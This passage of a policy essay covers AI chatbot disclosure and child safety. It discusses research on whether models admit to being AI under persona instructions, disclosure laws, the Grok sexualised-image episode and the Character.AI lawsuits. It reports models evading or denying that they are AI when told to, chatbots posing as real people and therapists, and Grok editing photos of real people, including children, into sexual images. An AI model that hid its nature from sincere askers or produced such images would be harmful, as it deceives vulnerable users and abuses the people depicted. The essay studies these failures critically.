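Ten messages later she writes, "Sorry, leaving the story for a second. It's been a horrible month. Is there actually somebody there?" She has said she is leaving the story, dropped the traveller's voice and mentioned her own life, so the assistant should tell her that it is an AI and that no person is writing the replies. It should then respond to what she said about her month, and can offer to go back to the lighthouse when she likes. It shouldn't add that nobody will read the conversation, because the company's reviewers might.

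A harder case is a message that simply reads "Are you really there, Tom?" Let p be the probability that she means it sincerely, D the harm of deceiving her if she does, and S the harm of interrupting the story if she doesn't. Staying in character has an expected harm of p × D, and stepping out has an expected harm of (1 − p) × S. Stepping out is therefore better when

p > S / (S + D)

If deceiving the user would be 20 times as bad as spoiling a moment of the story, the assistant should break character whenever the chance that she is sincerely asking whether it is an AI is above 1/21, or about 5%. The assistant can also reduce the harm to the story, S, by answering in one sentence and then returning to the scene.

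Gausen and colleagues propose that a chatbot should clearly admit to being an AI whenever a user directly asks whether it is an AI or a human, even during role-play. The model doesn't have to judge whether the question is sincere. It may still answer yes to questions about its role, such as "Are you my girlfriend?" or "Are you a maths tutor?" This rule is easier to train and test than Anthropic's, but it would interrupt some scenes that users had deliberately set up. It also doesn't clearly cover some wordings. Wongbandue asked whether Billie was "real", which mentions neither AI nor humans, and a narrowly trained model might treat that as a question about the character.

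The stricter rule makes most sense for personas that a company wrote, since the user never agreed to the fiction. When the user invented the character, it is better to let the model judge whether the user sincerely wants to know if they are talking to an AI, even if it is occasionally wrong, provided it breaks character when in doubt.

### How often models admit to being an AI

Gausen and colleagues tested six models in text by asking whether they were AI. They worded the question 20 ways and asked each version ten times under each of 35 sets of instructions, for 7,000 replies per model. Some instructions described a helpful assistant, while others described a character, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane. Some also told the model to stay in character, or never to say it was an AI. Another model graded the replies and counted only a clear admission as disclosure.

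The researchers had made up the questions, all in English. *RealityTest* (2026), a larger benchmark from the same UK institute, AISI, instead collected 3,152 written and spoken questions in five languages from 784 participants in 49 countries. Its researchers gave the participants realistic situations, such as a chat with a bank or a dating match, and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers then gave 17 text models and six speech models roles based on those situations, with no instruction about disclosure, and asked them the direct questions.

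Among text models, the share of replies that clearly disclosed that the writer was an AI ranged from 8% to 92%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 52%. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of replies and its later GPT-5.1 in 86%. Google's models had some of the lowest rates. These differences suggest that training can greatly increase disclosure, and that choosing a well-known company's model does little to guarantee it.

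Instructions had an even larger effect. The right-hand column below covers the benchmark's three best text models and three best speech models.

| Instructions to the model | Gausen and colleagues, text models | *RealityTest*, best models |
|---|---|---|
| No character or role | Almost 100% for most models | 75–91% |
| A character or role | Under 50% for most models | 52–78% |
| The same, and stay in character | Lower still | Lower still |
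| The same, and never admit to being an AI | Under 1.5% for every model | 3–27% |

Businesses routinely give their chatbots a name and a role without meaning to deceive anyone, and this can be enough to stop a model from saying it is an AI. The last row matters for fraud. With no role, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was an AI in close to 90% of replies, but a single sentence telling it not to brought this below 5%. When Gausen and colleagues added an instruction to always disclose when asked, models that also had contrary instructions still disclosed less than 25% of the time.

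Both studies count evasive replies as failures, along with outright claims to be human, so their figures don't show how often models lie. A reply like "That's kinda deep for me" doesn't help the user, but it isn't false. Opus 4.6's result therefore doesn't establish that the model broke Anthropic's rule against denying that it is an AI, but it does show that the rule didn't produce clear answers.

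*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, included a smaller test of the case that matters most to fraud victims, in which a model has been told to keep up a human persona. Researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 that instruction, then asked each model five plain questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. No model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 replies. With no admissions in 100 replies, a model's true rate could still be about 3%, but that would be little help to a victim. All three models are now old, and the *RealityTest* results suggest that newer ones do somewhat better under such instructions, but not nearly well enough.

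Assistants given a professional persona often don't say that they are AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) describes a test in which 16 open-weight models were asked about their claimed expertise, but not whether they were AI. In reply to the first question, models playing a financial adviser acknowledged being an AI 35.4% of the time, and those playing a neurosurgeon 3.8%. A general instruction to be honest raised the overall rate only from 22.7% to 26.2%. Telling the models to answer honestly "if asked about your true nature" raised it to 66.6%, and they could still play the role. Any business that gives its chatbot a professional persona could add that instruction now, but it won't stop fraudsters, who can leave it out.

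#### Wording, voice and long conversations

In *RealityTest*, the wording of the question explained 26% of the variation in text results, compared with 18% for the choice of model. For speech, wording and delivery explained 37% and the choice of model 10%. A company that tests its chatbot with a few standard questions could therefore get a misleading result. Questions written by a model are a poor substitute for questions written by people, because they were much less varied.

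Only 31% of the participants' responses asked directly whether the speaker was an AI. Others asked whether the speaker was married, requested a video call, or looked for another way to check. People were less direct with a dating match, probably because the question could insult a real person. If a chatbot admitted to being an AI in 90% of replies to direct questions and never otherwise, only about 28% of these responses (0.31 × 0.9) would have led it to say so. The participants also knew that they were supposed to find out, whereas someone who suspects nothing won't ask. Truthful answers therefore can't replace an opening notice.

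The evidence on voice is mixed. Gausen and colleagues found that GPT-4o disclosed more often in voice than in text. In *RealityTest*, the four models tested in both forms disclosed less often in speech, by one to ten percentage points. Gausen and colleagues used the same questions in text and in synthetic voices, while *RealityTest* used recordings of people whose spoken questions differed from the written ones, so neither result establishes whether voice makes disclosure more or less likely. Disclosure in voice is still particularly important because a caller may have no screen on which to see a label.

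Disclosure didn't consistently get worse in long conversations, even though safeguards generally tend to weaken in them. After 20 turns, the same model might disclose that it was an AI much more often in one scenario and much less often in another, although OpenAI's GPT-Audio models showed a worrying decline. A company therefore has to test long conversations on its own product.

OpenAI's published scores are too broad to show how reliably its models admit to being an AI. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o followed the Model Spec in 72% of test cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%, but it gives no separate figure for this. The test has 596 prompts for 225 rules, an average of fewer than three per rule, and uses everyday requests rather than attempts to make the model misbehave.

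### Does knowing change anything?

Disclosure can change what people do if they would otherwise have believed they were talking to a person. In a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, a financial services company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot that didn't disclose what it was sold as much as proficient human staff. When it said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by about 80%, which shows why a company might prefer not to tell customers.

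Disclosure can also change how people feel about a conversation. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found in 2024 that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than those written by humans, but that people felt less heard once they learned a message came from AI. Some of the comfort depended on people believing that a human wrote the message, or at least on their not thinking about who did.

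Attachment is different, because most users of companion apps already know they are talking to software. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, even though all of them knew it was an AI. The study can't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, but it shows that people can become dependent on a chatbot without being deceived. Gausen and colleagues add that synthetic speech seems more like a person than text does, even to people who know it is artificial.

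Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human are unlikely to help people who have knowingly chosen to confide in one, and may hurt some of them. Telling an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human could make them feel more alone. Users may also have chosen a chatbot because it isn't a person who could judge them, in which case they are being warned about the feature they wanted.

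One reply is that people who know at first that they are talking to an AI can become less sure over time. *RealityTest* treats companion use this way. Someone in that position could also be isolated, so the people whom a reminder might distress can overlap with those who most need one. Another reply is that the wording matters, since a message that suggests a break and a call to a friend is kinder than a bare statement that nobody is there. Both replies are reasonable, but neither shows that reminders reduce attachment. A companion service could test this by randomly assigning users to different reminders, or to none, and tracking their loneliness and use for several months.

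The objection is much weaker against truthful answers. A person who sincerely asks wants to know, and a comforting lie leaves them to make decisions based on something false, as Wongbandue did. The objection is also weak against an opening notice, which appears before any attachment has formed. Repeated reminders have the least evidence behind them of any form of disclosure, and people may soon learn to ignore a message that never changes.

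### What disclosure laws require

Lawmakers have nevertheless relied heavily on notices and reminders. California's SB 243 and New York's AI companion law cover chatbots that can act as companions, while Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that interact directly with people. The table lists each law's main disclosure duties as enacted.

| | California SB 243 | New York companion law | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
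|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Who must act | Operators of companion chatbots | Operators of AI companions | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people |
| When to disclose | If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human, and always to users the operator knows are minors | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day | By the first interaction at the latest |
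| How often to repeat it | At least every three hours for known minors, with a suggestion to take a break | At least every three hours for all users | No set interval |
| Main exceptions | Customer service and productivity tools, some video game characters and simple voice assistants | Customer service, internal business tools, and tools for efficiency, research or technical help | Cases where it is obvious that the system is an AI, and some systems that the law authorises for fighting crime |

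In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. The proposal would give systems already on the market more time to comply with Article 50's requirement to mark AI-generated content, but it would not delay the article's requirement to tell people that they are talking to an AI.

The laws differ most in whose point of view decides whether a notice is required. California requires one if a reasonable person would be misled, and the EU requires one unless it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. A company could argue that an ordinary adult would have understood that Billie was an AI, but Wongbandue didn't. The EU Act's preamble partly addresses this problem, since it says providers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is also meant for them.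 New York avoids the problem by requiring the notice whether or not anyone would be misled.

The laws also differ in scope. The EU rule covers customer service directly, while both state companion laws exempt it. In the *RealityTest* survey, about 90% of the experiences of uncertainty that people in the UK described involved customer service. Other state laws cover some of these cases. Maine requires businesses to disclose a chatbot that could mislead consumers into thinking it is human, and an older California law bans concealing that a bot is a bot in order to sell something or influence a vote.

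None of the three laws in the table specifies what a chatbot must reply when a user asks whether it is human. A service could show a notice at the start, repeat it every three hours and still run a persona that insists it is real in between. Regulators might well treat that as deceptive, particularly in California, where such a claim would help to show that a reasonable person could be misled. But the duty that would have mattered most to Wongbandue has to be inferred from these laws. Lawmakers could add a sentence requiring that a chatbot never claim to be human to a user who sincerely asks, and outsiders could test compliance by asking.

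## Laws, regulators and lawsuits

A rule about disclosure or sexual role-play protects users only if somebody can enforce it. Four kinds of law put outside pressure on companies. Criminal law punishes people, and sometimes companies, who make child sexual abuse material or the tools for it. Product duties require a service to have certain protections even if nobody has been harmed. Consumer protection law punishes businesses that mislead customers or treat them unfairly. Civil liability lets an injured person or a bereaved family claim compensation.

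| Kind of law | Example | Who can act | What they must prove | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law | UK image-generator offence (not in force in August 2026) | Prosecutors | Someone made, adapted, possessed or supplied a tool meant for creating abuse images | Up to five years in prison |
| Product duties | UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom, the communications regulator | A service covered by the Act failed in its duty to assess or reduce risks | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
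| Product duties | California's SB 243 | Anyone injured by a violation | The operator broke the law and this caused the injury | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation, legal costs and a court order |
| Consumer protection | US Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A business practice was deceptive or unfair | An order to change, with fines for breaking it |
| Civil liability | Product liability and negligence | The injured person or their family | A defective product or a careless company caused the harm | Compensation |

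Causation is usually the hardest thing to prove in a lawsuit over a teenager's death. The family has to show that the chatbot contributed to the death, even if the teenager also had depression or trouble at school. A regulator enforcing a duty to include a protection in a product only has to show that the company failed to provide it.

### Criminal law and the makers of image generators

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or possess CSAM. The legal definition includes computer-generated images that a viewer could not tell apart from a photograph of a real minor. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on sexual images that appeared to show minors, because they could be made without involving a child. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower definition and a separate offence for obscene images of minors, including minors who do not exist.

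Prosecutors used the obscenity offence in 2024 against a Wisconsin man accused of making thousands of images with Stable Diffusion. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images, citing a 1969 ruling that protects the private possession of obscene material at home, but let the charges of producing and distributing them stand. US law therefore restricts making and sharing images of wholly invented children more firmly than it restricts possessing them.

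These laws mostly affect users. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company knew about a particular picture when its model made it, and a company that offers a general image generator rarely has that knowledge.

The UK has gone further by creating an offence that covers AI models specially trained to make CSAM. AI-generated CSAM was already illegal there, but these models were not, according to the government's factsheet on abuse material in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The factsheet describes a web page, found by the Internet Watch Foundation, with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Until the new offence takes effect, someone who possesses such a model but no images may not be committing a crime.

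Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it illegal to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images. The definition of a thing includes programs, electronic information and services, so it covers both a downloadable model and a website that runs one. The maximum sentence is five years. If a company commits the offence, any director who consented to or connived at it is guilty too.

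The prosecution must show that someone made or adapted the tool for that use. A person charged with possessing or supplying it has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect. There are also defences for people investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, and the Act separately lets ministers authorise outside testers.

According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the Act contains no such exemption, so developers have to rely on the words "made or adapted for use". An ordinary image generator that can be misused was not made for abuse. The position is less clear for a developer who keeps supplying one version of its model after learning that people download it mainly to make CSAM, because the developer may never have adapted anything for that purpose. A court would have to decide, and I expect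 the developer would win on the present wording.

Sites that host other people's models have a clearer incentive to act on reports. A site commits no offence by storing an abuse image generator if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly once it finds out. A site that ignores a credible report would lose that protection.

The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but most of its offences did not take effect then. Only certain provisions came into force on 29 June, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a guide for police forces by the law firm DWF. The table shows the position in the official text of August 2026.

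| Provision | Maximum sentence | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Making, possessing or supplying an abuse image generator | 5 years | Not in force |
| Possessing a guide to creating abuse images | 3 years | Not in force |
| Running or moderating an online service in order to facilitate child sexual abuse | 10 years | Not in force |
| Making a company liable for crimes its senior managers commit in their role | Depends on the crime | In force since 29 June 2026 |
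| Power to extend the Online Safety Act to more AI services | None | In force since 29 April 2026 |

Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, UK ministers decide when the image-generator offence takes effect in England and Wales, while the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities set their own dates. The offence covers tools that make photographs or realistic imitations of them and, in every part of the UK except Scotland, tools for certain drawings and cartoons.

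### The chatbot offence that Parliament rejected

On 18 March 2026 the House of Lords voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, a briefing by the law firm RPC. The House of Commons rejected the proposal on 14 April, Figueiredo (2026) reported the next day in *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*. The government offered Parliament a power to regulate chatbots later.

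Another law firm, Wiggin, nevertheless wrote in *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* that the finished *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to create, supply or make available a chatbot that produces prohibited content. This appears to be a mistake. The part of the Act that deals with AI services contains a power to make regulations and a duty to report on progress, but no such offence. The government's general factsheet on the Act lists 78 measures, and none is a chatbot offence. Wiggin probably described the version that the Lords had approved.

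A chatbot company could still commit a crime if it built its service to make abuse images, because the image-generator offence covers services. The Act also creates an offence of making or supplying "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate images. But neither offence covers sexual conversation in text.

In the Lords' debate on 16 April, the minister, Lord Hanson, said that both sides wanted to protect children but differed over what would be "most effective and enforceable". An opposing peer objected that the government had replaced a specific offence with an open-ended power and a progress report that would "protect absolutely no one today", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

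Regulation seems better than criminal law for mainstream assistants. Any language model will produce something forbidden if enough people try for long enough, so a crime defined by what a chatbot produces would either apply to every developer or need so many defences that few prosecutions would succeed. A regulator can instead assess whether the company took reasonable steps, which is a more useful test. But the critics were right about the delay, because the government only began consulting on the new rules more than seven months after the Act became law.

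### Which AI services Ofcom can reach

The Online Safety Act of 2023 mainly regulates search engines and services where users share content with one another. Parliament did not write it with chatbots in mind, and whether it covers a particular chatbot depends on technical details that have little to do with risk.

RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* summarises how Ofcom reads the Online Safety Act. The Act covers chatbots that search several websites or databases, and services that let users share a chatbot's output with other users. It also covers chatbots that can generate pornography, which must use "highly effective" age assurance. A chatbot that does none of these things and only talks to one user at a time is outside the Act. The government's *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) called this an "uneven application" to generative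 AI.

The pornography rule gives Ofcom one way to act against companion services. Wiggin reports that Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Novi, which offers chatbot characters, had good enough age checks. But a character that is romantic with a fourteen-year-old without producing pornography would not break that rule.

On 16 November 2026 Ofcom announced many additions to its codes of practice, which describe how companies can meet their duties under the Act. According to the updated version of Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2025), certain providers should use technology that can detect both new and known abuse images. More services should use hash matching, including those that host user-uploaded pornography. Providers should ban users who generate, share or upload material that sexually exploits children. They should also protect children from contact by strangers, and use highly effective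 age assurance to identify children unless they give every user the same protection.

These measures were not in force when Ofcom announced them. Either House of Parliament can object during a 40-day scrutiny period, according to the online safety minister's statement to Parliament, *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026). If neither does, Ofcom may issue the codes, and they take effect 21 days later. Martin (2026) expects this to happen in February 2027 (*UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*).

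The measures will do less for AI services than the list suggests. They apply only to services that the Act already covers, so the new codes exclude any one-to-one chatbot that falls outside it. Martin adds that the duty to look for new abuse images applies only to content that users share publicly. This duty could make a real difference on a platform where people post AI-generated pictures. It would not require an assistant to check a photograph that someone uploads to a private conversation, where much of the known misuse of AI tools begins.

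Ofcom limited the detection measures partly because of concerns about accuracy. It had also proposed automatic detection of fraud but dropped this, saying it was highly confident only in the tools for detecting abuse images. Martin reports that the permanent bans have exceptions for victims, and possibly for people who promptly report unwanted images. Without such exceptions, someone could get an enemy banned by sending them an abuse image.

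#### Closing the gap

The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulation to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit serious offences. Ministers could require chatbot companies, including foreign ones with UK users, to assess their risks, report abuse material and pay Ofcom's fees. They could also exempt some kinds of service.

On 8 December 2026 the government opened a seven-week consultation on how to use the power. In *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), DCMS, the department responsible for online safety, says the consultation covers image, video and audio generators as well as chatbots, and promises regulations in 2027.

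Even then, the UK would have dealt with only one of the three harms. The power covers only illegal content, and it is generally legal for a chatbot to tell a teenager that it loves her, or to tell a confused pensioner that it is a real woman. Ministers would need different legislation to require companies to prevent either.

Some people who support the power's purpose worry about its breadth. A critic quoted in Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* objects to the use of such wide-ranging powers. Members of Parliament can approve or reject regulations but usually cannot amend them, so they have much less say than they would over a new Act. But an Act would probably take longer, and the products will have changed again by the time it passes. Using regulations is a reasonable compromise as long as ministers keep them close to the illegal content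 that Parliament debated.

### The Grok image episode

The gap in the Online Safety Act became a practical problem in January 2026 because of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok has its own app and website, and also an account on X, Musk's social network, where users can address it in public. In late December 2025, many users began replying to other people's photographs and asking Grok to undress the person or put them in a bikini. Grok often complied and posted the edited image publicly below the original. Most of the targets were women, but some were children.

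This design made image abuse much easier because users did not have to find a special tool, upload a photograph or send the result to anyone. People often discovered the images of themselves in replies to their own posts, and each image showed other users how easy it was to make more.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok had posted. The estimate for children implies that about 100 pictures in the sample were of this kind:

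20,000 × (23,000 / 4,600,000) = 100

With a count of 100, chance alone could move the estimate by about a fifth in either direction, so the sample supports a figure of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in judging what counts as sexualised and who looks under 18. The count included people in swimwear and underwear, so many of the pictures would not meet the legal definition of CSAM. The New York Times separately estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The two counts used different methods, but both totals for sexualised images were in the millions.

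Some of the images were clearly criminal. The Internet Watch Foundation said in January that its analysts had found sexual images of girls aged 11 to 13 on a dark web forum, where users said they had made them with Grok.

X first blamed users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images and made users easier to identify, but it also made the feature a paid product, and the separate app still worked. On 14 January X said it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, including for subscribers. It also promised to block such images where they are illegal.

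These changes did not fully work. When Reuters reporters later asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and their colleagues, all adults, it complied with most of the requests, including some in which they said the person had not consented. Filtering requests or finished pictures, as other companies already did, would have stopped much of this.

Regulators reacted within days, although their formal investigations have taken much longer.

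| Authority | Action | What it could lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 | Loss of users until the company offered assurances |
| Ofcom | Opened an investigation into X in January 2026 | A fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation and ordered xAI to stop in January 2026 | A lawsuit under state law |
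| European Commission | Opened proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026 | A fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

Indonesia and Malaysia used the bluntest measure, a block, which took effect fastest because no one had to prove a breach first. Ofcom was still giving updates on its Grok investigation nine months later (*Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest*, 2026). An investigation this long can still lead to a large fine, but it does not help the people whose pictures spread in the first week.

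Ofcom could investigate X because X is a social network where users share content. DCMS says that Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service in the same way. If someone used the same company's model to make a picture of a child, Ofcom's powers would therefore have depended on which of the two services they used.

### American duties to protect children

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, imposes child-protection duties as well as disclosure rules. An operator of a companion chatbot that knows a user is a minor must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing visual material of sexually explicit conduct or directly stating that the minor should engage in such conduct. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

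The sexual content rule covers explicit pictures and direct encouragement, but does not clearly cover a sexual story told in text. It does not cover romance at all, so a chatbot could tell a thirteen-year-old that it loves her without breaking the rule. OpenAI's own ban on romantic language with teenagers is much stricter.

The word "knows" is another weakness. A company that never tries to work out its users' ages will know about fewer minors, so it may have fewer duties than a competitor with a good age prediction system. It is also unclear how confident a prediction must be to count as knowledge. If a model estimates a 70% chance that a user is fifteen, a lawyer could argue either that the company knows the user is a minor or that it doesn't.

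SB 243 gives users a right to sue, which many technology laws lack. Anyone injured by a violation can claim their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A single $1,000 claim would matter little to a large company, but if 10,000 users each proved one violation and an injury, the minimum damages would be $10 million. The need to prove an injury will keep many of these claims out of court, especially when the harm is distress or dependence with no medical record.

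Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243 in October 2025. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as sexually explicit exchanges or encouraging self-harm. Newsom argued that this could amount to a complete ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, because no developer can show that a language model is incapable of producing a given kind of text. A duty to keep the risk below a level that outsiders can test would have been easier to meet and enforce.

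US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age. It would also make it a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $100,000, to offer minors a chatbot that solicits sexual conduct. The threat of prosecution would probably matter more than the fine to a company worth billions.

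### The FTC and the state attorneys general

The FTC can act against a chatbot company without a chatbot-specific law because the FTC Act bans deceptive and unfair practices in general. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A companion service that advertises itself as safe for teenagers while its characters engage them in sexual role-play could plausibly be both deceptive and unfair.

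The FTC's main limitation is that it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban. It can obtain an order requiring the company to change, and can seek fines if the company breaks the order. These orders often last 20 years, so even a first case can be a serious burden.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies (the maker of Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they test for harm, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. It issued the orders as part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law, though it can use what it learns to open cases. Such orders are also one of the few ways to obtain internal test results that companies would not publish.

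State attorneys general can act under similar state laws and can often seek fines for a first violation. In August 2025, after the news about Meta's chatbot guidelines, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would be held responsible for harming children. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the company had endangered children and misled the public about safety.

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, after investigators posing as children on Facebook and Instagram received sexual content and approaches from adults. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. The maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation, so the total implies at least 75,000 violations. Meta said it would appeal.

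The verdict in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta was about social networks, and it does not establish that the company's chatbots broke the law. But internal documents the state filed in January 2026 showed that Meta's safety staff had objected to companions that could engage in romantic role-play with minors. New Mexico said Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had rejected their advice, while Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively. Outsiders would probably never have seen the documents without a lawsuit, because no law required Meta to publish them.

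### The Character.AI lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI in 2023, when he was 14. Over the following months he became intensely attached to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His family noticed that he was withdrawing from school and from things he used to enjoy, but did not know why. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with the character.

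His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that the characters had sexual conversations with her son, and that some presented themselves as a real person, a licensed therapist and an adult lover. Google was a defendant because the founders had previously worked there and, in 2024, it had rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

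Garcia mainly argued that Character.AI was a defective product. If a car's brakes fail, the injured driver usually has to prove only that the car had a defect and that the defect caused the injury, not that the manufacturer meant harm. Garcia said the defects included a lack of proper age checks and a design that made characters seem human. She also claimed that the company had been negligent and had broken Florida's consumer protection law.

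Character.AI replied that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected its output as speech, and that its users had a right to receive it. Courts had rejected earlier lawsuits that blamed songs, films and games for suicides. The company argued that a conversation with a chatbot deserved the same protection, whatever technology produced it.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech, because the company had not explained why words produced by a language model should qualify. She allowed the product claims to proceed as far as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also let the claims against Google proceed.

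The distinction between a chatbot's design and its words is useful because courts can judge the design without deciding which sentences a chatbot may write. A missing age check is a design choice, and so is a system that lets a sexual conversation with a child continue for weeks. The distinction is harder to apply when the alleged defect is what the character said. For example, a complaint that the product should not have told a user that it loved him is about both design and words.

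No higher court has reviewed Conway's ruling, and it does not bind other judges. In January 2026 the parties told the court that Garcia and families with similar cases in Texas, Colorado and New York had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. They did not disclose the terms. By settling, the families avoided years of litigation in which lawyers would have gone through their children's private messages, but no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

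The lawsuits seem to have changed the product faster than any regulator did. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors in October 2025, while the cases were pending and before SB 243 took effect. A company facing a trial over a child's death has a strong reason to act before the trial starts, but Character.AI was also under other pressures, including the FTC's inquiry, so nobody can say how much of the decision was due to the lawsuits.

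### The European Union and Australia

The EU relies on two general laws. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors and deal with illegal content, but like the UK's Online Safety Act, it suits social networks much better than private chats. The AI Act applies to chatbots directly. Besides its disclosure rule, it bans AI systems that exploit age-related vulnerabilities in a way that distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban might cover a companion that manipulated a lonely child into spending money, but a regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the harm.

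The original AI Act did not ban tools that make CSAM. After the Grok episode, the European Parliament and the member states' governments both supported adding such a ban. In May 2026, their negotiators provisionally agreed to ban AI systems for generating CSAM or intimate images of people without their consent, with a planned start in December 2026. Companies that break the ban would mainly face fines, unlike individuals convicted of the UK offence, who can go to prison.

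Australia has the most direct rules on companion chatbots. Its eSafety Commissioner enforces industry codes that since March 2026 have required these services to keep sexually explicit material away from children, using age assurance where the risk calls for it. An earlier standard, in force since December 2024, requires high-risk image generators and sites that distribute models to take steps against child sexual abuse material. Courts can impose penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

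The Australian rules are better designed than the British ones in one respect, because they apply based on what a service can do. A one-to-one chatbot therefore isn't exempt just because it doesn't search the web. But like SB 243, the Australian rules focus on sexual content and do much less about affection.

### Free speech and the patchwork of state laws

The free-speech objection is strongest in the United States. A law that forbids a chatbot from saying certain things to teenagers restricts speech because of its content, and courts usually require a very good reason for that. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, and held that children have free-speech rights. A teenager who wants an interactive love story could rely on the same principle.

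States can reply that courts have always treated sexual material differently. The Supreme Court has long allowed states to keep material from minors that adults may legally buy, and in June 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic sites to check visitors' ages. These rulings should protect a ban on sexually explicit role-play with minors. They offer much less support for a ban on romantic role-play, because a chaste declaration of love is not obscene for readers of any age.

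Lawmakers who want to restrict romantic companions would do better to regulate how the product behaves over time. A rule might bar a service from sending a child unprompted messages saying that a character misses her, or from making the character act hurt when she tries to leave. A court could treat these techniques for keeping customers as commercial conduct. The Garcia ruling gives that argument some support, but it came from only one trial judge.

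The objection has least force against abuse images of real children, which the First Amendment does not protect at all.

Companies also object that 50 states could produce 50 sets of rules. New York's and California's rules on reminders already differ. A small developer may find it expensive just to work out which definitions it falls under. Large companies can afford the lawyers, so a confusing mix of state rules could protect them from competition.

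In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law that would override state AI laws but leave state child safety laws in place. It did not expressly exempt child safety laws from the task force's challenges. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, so SB 243 remains enforceable unless Congress overrides it or a court blocks it.

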